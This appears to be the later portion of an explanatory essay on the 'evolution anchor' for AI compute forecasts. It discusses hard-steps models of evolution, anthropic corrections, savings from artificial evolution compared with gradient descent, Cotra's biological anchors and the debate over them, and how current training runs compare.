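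### How many hard steps fit

Carter originally assumed that Earth would be habitable for a total of 10 billion years, which allowed for only one or two hard steps, although Shulman and Bostrom report his limit as three. Later studies suggested that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly one to two billion years. Intelligence would then have appeared nearer the end of the habitable period than Carter had assumed, which made more hard steps plausible. He raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Watson (2008) put the number below about ten, with a best guess of four.

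Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, 21 percent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The formula gives the same answer if intelligence appeared four-fifths of the way through a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, since 0.8^7 is about 0.21.

| Hard steps | Average time of the last step, as a share of the habitable period | Chance of finishing within the first 80 percent |
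|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 10 | 91% | 11% |
| 14 | 93% | 4% |

Shulman and Bostrom use the 21 percent figure to argue for fewer than eight hard steps, but an outcome with a one-in-five chance is not surprising. The chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until there are 14 hard steps. The timing is much stronger evidence against hundreds of hard steps, so a long series of lucky improvements cannot explain the whole history of the brain.

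A limit on the number of hard steps doesn't limit how lucky Earth was. The rates cancel out, so the timing on Earth would look the same whether a single step had a chance of one in a hundred or one in 10^1000.

### The last six million years

Hard steps also rarely fall close together in the model, which is why Shulman and Bostrom allow for at most one since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If the last of seven steps has just happened, the chance that another happened in the preceding six million years is about 0.8 percent.

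Ege Erdil goes further in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, arguing that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. If intervals that short were typical, he says, evolution would have needed about 100 hard steps, which does not fit the time Earth has left. An average interval of six million years would in fact imply about 900 steps.

Whether Erdil is right depends on when the wait for the final step began. If only an ape could take that step, the wait was short, and the step is unlikely to have been hard. But if any fairly clever animal could have taken it, the wait may have lasted hundreds of millions of years, and the step happened to occur in an ape. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes the second view. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time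 in the last 500 million years, and he counts the emergence of humans as a hard step. On this view, the short time since the split from chimpanzees does not show that the final step was easy.

Catastrophes could also produce short intervals. Suppose an asteroid impact can undo a step by wiping out the organisms that achieved it. A planet then succeeds only if the remaining steps follow before the next impact, so the steps will appear close together on planets that succeed. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended Carter's model to include such setbacks. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer gap between catastrophes also gives hard steps more time to occur.

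### The case against hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three. Mills and colleagues accept that this spacing is consistent with Carter's model, but they dispute that each step must have been improbable because it seems to have happened only once.

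One alternative is that other lineages made the same step and died out. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic structures from a partnership between a cell and a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired similar structures independently 90 to 140 million years ago, although biologists had long considered the first event unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If this small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that the step happened twice.

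The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from repeating it, either by filling the niche or by changing the environment. Early life, for example, eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that human intelligence may have evolved more than once, and that our species may then have driven the other species that had it to extinction.

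Mills and colleagues argue that intelligence appeared so late because Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life until geological and biological processes changed it, for instance by raising oxygen levels. Each step could have followed fairly quickly once conditions allowed it. This challenges Carter's assumption that nothing would have delayed an easy process for billions of years. They present their account as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

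In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps may have had to wait for the right conditions, but he sees no reason why these waits should be about as long as each other and about as long as the time Earth has left. We would expect this pattern if the steps were hard. He also thinks some very unlikely step is needed to explain why we see no aliens, and Mills and colleagues would have to place that step somewhere else.

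Hanson suggests that an evolutionary step could be a "try-once" step, in which a system settles permanently into one state and has only a small chance of settling into the right one. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, nervous systems may evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear usually cannot develop into human-level intelligence, and it fills the niches that a better design would need. Earth would then have been very lucky, but the dates of its evolutionary steps would not show it. An engineer building AI could avoid this trap by starting again with a different design.

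Watson's 2025 paper falls between the two positions. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If these periods add up to D years, the last of n steps occurs on average at

(n × T + D) / (n + 1)

The original model fits best with four hard steps if the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and intelligence appeared 80 percent of the way through. Adding a delay of 1.5 billion years lowers the best fit to between two and three steps. One is the emergence of humans, and Watson considers oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus the best candidates for the others.

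Astronomers may eventually be able to test these accounts. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, they should almost never find oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life on other planets. If there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on inhabited planets that are old enough. Oxygen can form without life, so finding it together with methane would be much better evidence of life than finding it alone.

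### How large the correction is

The simplest correction multiplies Earth's search by 10^k, as if an engineer had to simulate one planet after another and start from nothing each time. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) pointed out that this is too pessimistic, because one long run keeps the steps it has already completed and so is worth much more than many separate runs of the same total length.

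*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* quantifies this idea. Erdil starts from Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand far enough to be visible from a great distance. From the distances between civilisations in that model, he infers that a planet has about a 10^−20 chance of producing one in 10 billion years. If there are n hard steps, the chance grows with time t as t^n, so a run has to last about 10^(20/n) times as long to have a good chance of success. With ten hard steps, that factor is only 100.

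Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. They summarise Erdil's correction as zero to six orders of magnitude, which puts Cotra's anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. The table applies Erdil's formula to Cotra's figure.

| Equally difficult hard steps | Increase in the length of the run | Corrected anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 FLOP |
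| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 FLOP |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 FLOP |

More hard steps make the correction smaller. The overall chance is fixed at 10^−20, so with more steps, each one must be more likely. Watson's revised estimate of two or three steps would therefore put the correction at the top of Erdil's range or well above it.

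The formula also assumes that the steps are equally difficult, and nothing in the timing supports that assumption. Suppose there are two hard steps, with chances of one in 100 and one in 10^18 per habitable period. Together they are about as unlikely as two steps with chances of one in 10^10 each. But the run has to last about 10^18 habitable periods instead of 10^10, because almost all of that time is spent waiting for the harder step. Equal difficulty gives the smallest correction for a given number of steps and a given overall chance, so the correction could exceed six orders of magnitude.

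The timing of any luck also matters. Cotra's total covers only the period since the first neurons. If Earth was lucky in the origin of life or of photosynthesis, an engineer who can start with nervous systems doesn't need to repeat that luck. Similarly, the zero at the bottom of Erdil's range is based on the argument that everything relevant to general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, too recently to include a hard step. As with the final step to human intelligence, this argument assumes that the wait began with apes.

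If one hard step occurred after the first neurons, the correction factor is 1 divided by that step's probability. Under Erdil's figures, with four equally difficult steps, that factor would be roughly 10^5. If that one step accounted for all of Earth's luck, the factor would be 10^20. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes such a step unlikely in the middle of the period, but doesn't make it unlikely at the beginning, when neurons evolved, or at the end.

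The figure of 10^−20 is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that advanced civilisations usually expand and that we would see them if they were common. If most of them never expand, or die out early, intelligence could be much more common and the correction much smaller. The chance could also be far lower than 10^−20. Erdil acknowledges that in an infinite universe intelligence would evolve somewhere however small the chance, so our existence sets no lower limit on it.

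## Comparing the count with AI training

Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP includes every test in which natural selection was inefficient or favored traits other than intelligence. An engineer building AI by artificial evolution could leave many of these out. The companies that train today's largest AI models mostly use a different kind of search, so a comparison with their work also has to account for what they get without searching.

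### What an engineer could skip

Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immunity and digestion, whereas an engineer could select for intelligence directly.

In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues tried something similar with guppies. They bred some lines from fish with large brains for their body size and others from fish with small ones. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 percent between the two sets of lines. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and 19 percent fewer young in their first brood. Those costs would have put them at a disadvantage in a stream, but here the experimenters chose the parents by brain size. Large-brained females did better when tested on telling quantities apart, though brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence.

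Natural selection is also a very noisy test. Suppose an animal leaves one surviving offspring on average, with a standard deviation of one. The average for n carriers of a new variant then has a standard error of 1/√n. If the variant raises the average by 1 percent, its advantage equals the standard error only when n reaches 10,000. An engineer whose test had a standard deviation of 0.1 would need 100 carriers to reach the same point.

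Population size is another source of waste. Cotra points out that the number of animals depends on how many a habitat can support, and that nothing adjusts it to save computation. In the model of competing mutations described earlier, an asexual population of 10^12 needed about 300,000 times as many births as one of 10^6 to make the same progress. The difference would be smaller for most animals because they reproduce sexually.

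Avoiding repeated lethal mutations, which look like the most obvious waste, would remove many births from the count but very little of the 10^41 FLOP, since embryos that die before they grow neurons add nothing to that total. At a mutation rate of 3 × 10^−9 per letter, each single-letter change arises once in about 5 × 10^8 nematode births. Even if the 3 × 10^30 births since the first nervous systems were split evenly among a million species, each change would have arisen about 6 × 10^15 times in each species. A computer could record that a change is lethal and rarely test it again.

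Shulman and Bostrom's possible savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude lead to very different totals:

| Saving, in orders of magnitude | Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP | Applied to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^46 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 |

The largest saving would reduce Cotra's total to 10^16 FLOP, which makes no sense because, at her rate for the human brain, that is only enough to run one brain for ten seconds. Running one from birth to the age of 32 takes 10^24 FLOP. Unless candidates could learn much faster than people do, testing even one of them would therefore limit the saving to 17 orders of magnitude. The largest saving is possible when the total is based on the most detailed neuron models, because most of it could come from simulating less biology.

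Nobody can narrow the range much further. Measuring the saving in computation directly would require evolving human-level intelligence on a computer and comparing the computation used with nature's, which would make the forecast unnecessary. Adding up separate savings doesn't work well either, because they overlap. For example, a less noisy test would help allow a smaller population.

It is also hard to tell which parts of evolution were waste. Parasites and predators may have helped create conditions that favored intelligence. A small population uses less computation but loses variants that might be useful later. In Lenski's bacteria, the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations that did not provide it on their own, so an engineer who selected only for citrate use could have discarded them.

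### How many candidates artificial evolution has needed

Computer scientists have run evolutionary searches for decades, and the results show roughly what a given number of candidates can achieve. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built one of the least guided examples, AutoML-Zero, in 2020. It started with empty programs and made random changes using basic mathematical operations to find programs that could learn to classify small images. Even on some simple problems, only about one random program in 10^12 was acceptable.

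AutoML-Zero could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core, or between 10^8 and 10^9 a day, and it ran on many cores at once. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them, then added refinements that people already knew. The final program did slightly better than a simple hand-designed network. The researchers had chosen the operations, the size of the programs and the tests, so even this search relied on some human design.

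AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random mutation with a language model that reads the best programs so far and suggests changes. An automatic test scores each new program. AlphaEvolve typically needed thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, a 2023 forerunner with a weaker language model, needed millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method for such matrices had been to apply Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, which takes 49.

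Other researchers have returned to random changes, but in neural networks. In an evolution strategy, a computer makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method in 2025 to improve language models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. They needed only 30 copies per round and got better results than standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. Later that year, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, using populations of up to 262,144 copies.

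| Search | Where new candidates come from | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | Random changes to short programs | 10^8 to 10^9 a day per core | A small image classifier |
| FunSearch, 2023 | Suggestions from a language model | Millions | New mathematical constructions |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Suggestions from stronger language models | Thousands | Faster algorithms and new mathematical constructions |
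| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | Random changes to a trained language model | 30 per round | Better scores on a narrow task |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2025 | Random changes to an untrained language model | Up to 262,144 per round | A small language model |

Searches that begin with more knowledge need fewer candidates. Thirty copies were enough for Qiu and colleagues because their models had already learned language. Sarkar and colleagues started with a model that had not, and even with a far larger population they produced a much weaker model.

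A count of a few thousand candidates also excludes the computation used to train AlphaEvolve's language models and the work people did to write the code they learned from. The models needed to train on an enormous amount of human-written text and code before they could make useful suggestions.

These searches show that a better source of candidates can replace an enormous number of trials. None of them has gone from a simple network to general intelligence, so we can't tell from them how many trials that would take.

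### Why a training step is not a selection trial

Most large AI models learn by gradient descent. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures its error, and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. The list of these effects is the gradient. The computer then adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with new examples.

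Calculating the whole gradient takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, however many parameters there are. A random mutation provides much less information, because it changes some parameters and yields a single score, which shows whether that combination of changes helped.

Suppose a network has d parameters and an engineer tests n random changes, each altering every parameter, where n is much smaller than d. The direction of improvement estimated from these tests captures about n/d of the gradient's squared length. With a billion parameters and 262,144 random changes, this is less than 0.03 percent. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny showed that random search of this kind usually needs at most d times as many steps as gradient descent on well-behaved problems.

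For a large network, that could reduce the number of steps by nine or more orders of magnitude, though the real reduction is often much smaller. Only a few directions may matter in a network that is already well trained, which would explain why 30 copies could be enough. Gradient descent also requires an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, while evolution can work with any score and can change the design's structure.

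This makes it hard to say what counts as a trial in AI training. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each update used up to 3.2 million tokens, so training took roughly 100,000 updates. We could count this as one candidate, 100,000 successive candidates or 300 billion trials. None of these numbers is comparable with 3 × 10^30 nematode births, because each update draws on millions of predictions and changes billions of parameters.

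Searches guided by language models have a similar problem. A random mutator can only rule out bad changes by testing them. A language model can avoid many of them because of what it learned in training, so its suggestions are more like a programmer's drafts than like mutations.

Computation is a better common measure, but it also leaves out part of the search. Evolution had to find the brain's structure and learning rules. AI researchers do the corresponding work when they design networks and training methods, using their own brains and many smaller experiments. The computation for a final training run doesn't include this work.

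### How Cotra used the count

Cotra divided her probability among six biological comparisons and the possibility that all six were too low, rather than predicting that anyone would need 10^41 FLOP. The weights below are hers, and the typical amounts come from a 2022 summary of her report by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Basis for the estimate | Weight | Typical amount, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
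| One human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10^28 |
| A neural network somewhat larger than a brain, learning from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 10^32 |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| The same large network, with feedback after minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| The same large network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 15% | 10^37 |
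| All nervous systems over evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| More than any of these | 10% | Not specified |

Cotra gives the evolution anchor itself a weight of 10 percent, but she gives about 90 percent to the claim that the anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough. The second figure matters more for judging the count because it treats the count as an upper bound. She thinks someone could reasonably give a 25 percent chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but she sees no good case for 50 percent or more.

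One of her reasons is that 10^41 FLOP is so large. When she wrote, it was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford. It would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of 2020, with far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. Experts who doubted that machine learning could lead to transformative AI were usually not considering training on that scale, so she didn't give their doubts much weight there.

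She also compares evolution with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her estimate is less than all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

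The comparison is striking partly because it includes every nematode. If we count only the human line in the six million years since it split from chimpanzees, AlphaStar's training corresponds to 100 to 1,000 seconds of thinking by everyone alive at the time, which is still a tiny fraction of that period.

But AlphaStar is weak evidence about general intelligence. It could only play StarCraft, it first learned from recordings of human games, and natural selection didn't select for skill at StarCraft. Cotra also estimates that it needed 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, whereas a person can become good at the game in a few years. AlphaStar shows that engineers can produce a demanding skill with much less computation than evolution used, but not that they can produce every human skill that way.

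In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn adjusted Cotra's model and reduced the anchor's weight to 3 percent. He argued that gradient descent is far more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that engineers can use human knowledge to skip much of what evolution had to discover. This and his other changes, including a smaller model and faster progress in algorithms, moved the median date at which transformative AI would become affordable from about 2052 to 2036.

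### Whether evolution's computation predicts anything

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the date when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how each uses it.

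He applies the same argument to evolution, saying that people who invent and train new kinds of AI programs will use computation so differently from natural selection that the total for one is not a useful guide to the other. He recalls that someone presented a count of about 10^43 operations around 2006 and that he thought it was ridiculously high. He did not foresee that gradient descent would become the standard method, but he expected researchers to find something that needed less computation than repeating evolution, because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates.

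This objection is convincing if the count is meant as an estimate. Nothing about the 10^41 FLOP makes it more likely that engineers will need that amount than a billion times less. The count is easier to defend as an upper bound. Evolution shows that a certain amount of search was enough to find a brain, and engineers know roughly how that search worked. By contrast, knowing that a mind can run on 20 watts doesn't help an engineer who has no idea how to build a brain. To repeat the search, engineers would still need a suitable environment and test, and possibly some luck.

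Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation for which Cotra wrote her report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report gives a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. By the time an expensive method becomes affordable, someone will probably have used that method or a cheaper one.

Yudkowsky had already objected that the bound holds only if the compute-intensive method would work at all. He doubted that scaling up the language models of the time would get much further than GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something close to those models would probably be enough, given decades of further innovation. They were arguing mainly about Cotra's estimates for large neural networks. The evolution anchor is less exposed to this objection because evolution produced intelligence at least once.

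Karnofsky makes the same point more simply in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Even if human brains reason in some unique way, he argues, rerunning the history of natural selection should rediscover it. He calls the evolution estimate "very conservative" but notes that, with Cotra's projections for hardware, software and spending, it still implied about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100.

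Shulman gave another argument for focusing on computation in a reply to Yudkowsky, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute. Shulman argues that the computing power available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human research has grown by only a few. Better hardware also causes some of the progress in software, because researchers can run more experiments and use methods that were previously too slow.

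Alexander also quotes a test of this idea from chess. According to Paul Christiano, a modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. By this measure, hardware looks more important. But no realistic amount of hardware would have raised the 1995 program to the 2015 standard, so software mattered more for reaching new levels of performance.

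Shulman's answer gives forecasters a reason to consider computing power, but it doesn't show that the amount evolution used is the right amount to use. Another participant in the discussion, Charlie Steiner, objected that better software could change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude. If so, the requirement could be far below the evolution anchor even though computing power drove most of the progress.

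### Where training runs stand now

Cotra's forecast now looks too slow, though the count of organisms contributed little to the error. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with later data. She expected effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would improve by about 30 percent a year but which roughly tripled each year.

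Alexander finds that the highest and lowest biological comparisons roughly cancelled out, so a forecast that used only the middle one, a network about the size of a brain that learns over hours or days, would have given nearly the same dates. His review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

To compare a training run with evolution, we can calculate how long all the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate, which together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, would take to do as much computation as the run.

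| Computation | FLOP | Time at evolution's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 seconds |
| One human brain to age 32 | 10^24 | 0.1 seconds |
| Google's PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.25 seconds |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| The human line since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^35 | 60 to 600 years |
| The evolution anchor | 10^41 | 300 million years |

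Epoch AI noted in 2022 that PaLM's training was 17 orders of magnitude below the anchor. Its estimate for Grok 4, the largest it had published by September 2025, is a little over 14 orders of magnitude below. The computing power used in the largest runs grew about 3.6 times a year over the period Alexander covers. At that rate, the largest run in late 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, still more than 13 orders of magnitude short. Counting failed runs and smaller experiments might raise the AI total by a factor of ten or a hundred.

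Cotra's anchor is based on 2020 methods, so a fair comparison should also account for better algorithms in later models. Five years of improvement at three times a year is a factor of about 240, which makes Grok 4's training equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 and leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the gap would take another 11 or 12 years to close. Spending cannot keep growing that fast for so long, so this is not a realistic forecast. The algorithmic improvements also come from gradient-based training and might not make a rerun of evolution much more efficient.

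AI systems can already do a lot with this much smaller amount of computation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, where success is easy to check.

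For skills like these, the evolution anchor is an extremely loose bound. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, a model trained with as much computation as Grok 4 should be no more capable than what the first minute of nervous system evolution produced. The human line alone used at least 40 million times as much computation as Grok 4's training.

But these systems, unlike evolution, could learn from text, code and pictures that people had produced, and so take over knowledge that had required a great deal of human thinking. If each of the 117 billion people ever born had used 10^24 FLOP, the total would be about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of 10^41. The true contribution was probably much smaller, because most of that thinking never reached a book or a website and many of those people died young.

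An engineer who plans to train on human data can therefore treat the anchor as a very loose bound for much of what people do. This conclusion does not extend to evolving intelligence without that data, because AlphaStar, GPT-3 and their successors were not produced that way.

People also disagree about whether any current system has human-level intelligence. Those who think something important is missing, such as the ability to learn a new skill from little experience, can accept every result above and still hold that the missing part will take far more computation. We cannot infer how much more from success on technical tasks. The missing part might take only slightly more than today's largest training runs, or close to 10^41 FLOP. If evolution on Earth was lucky, a blind search for it could take even more.
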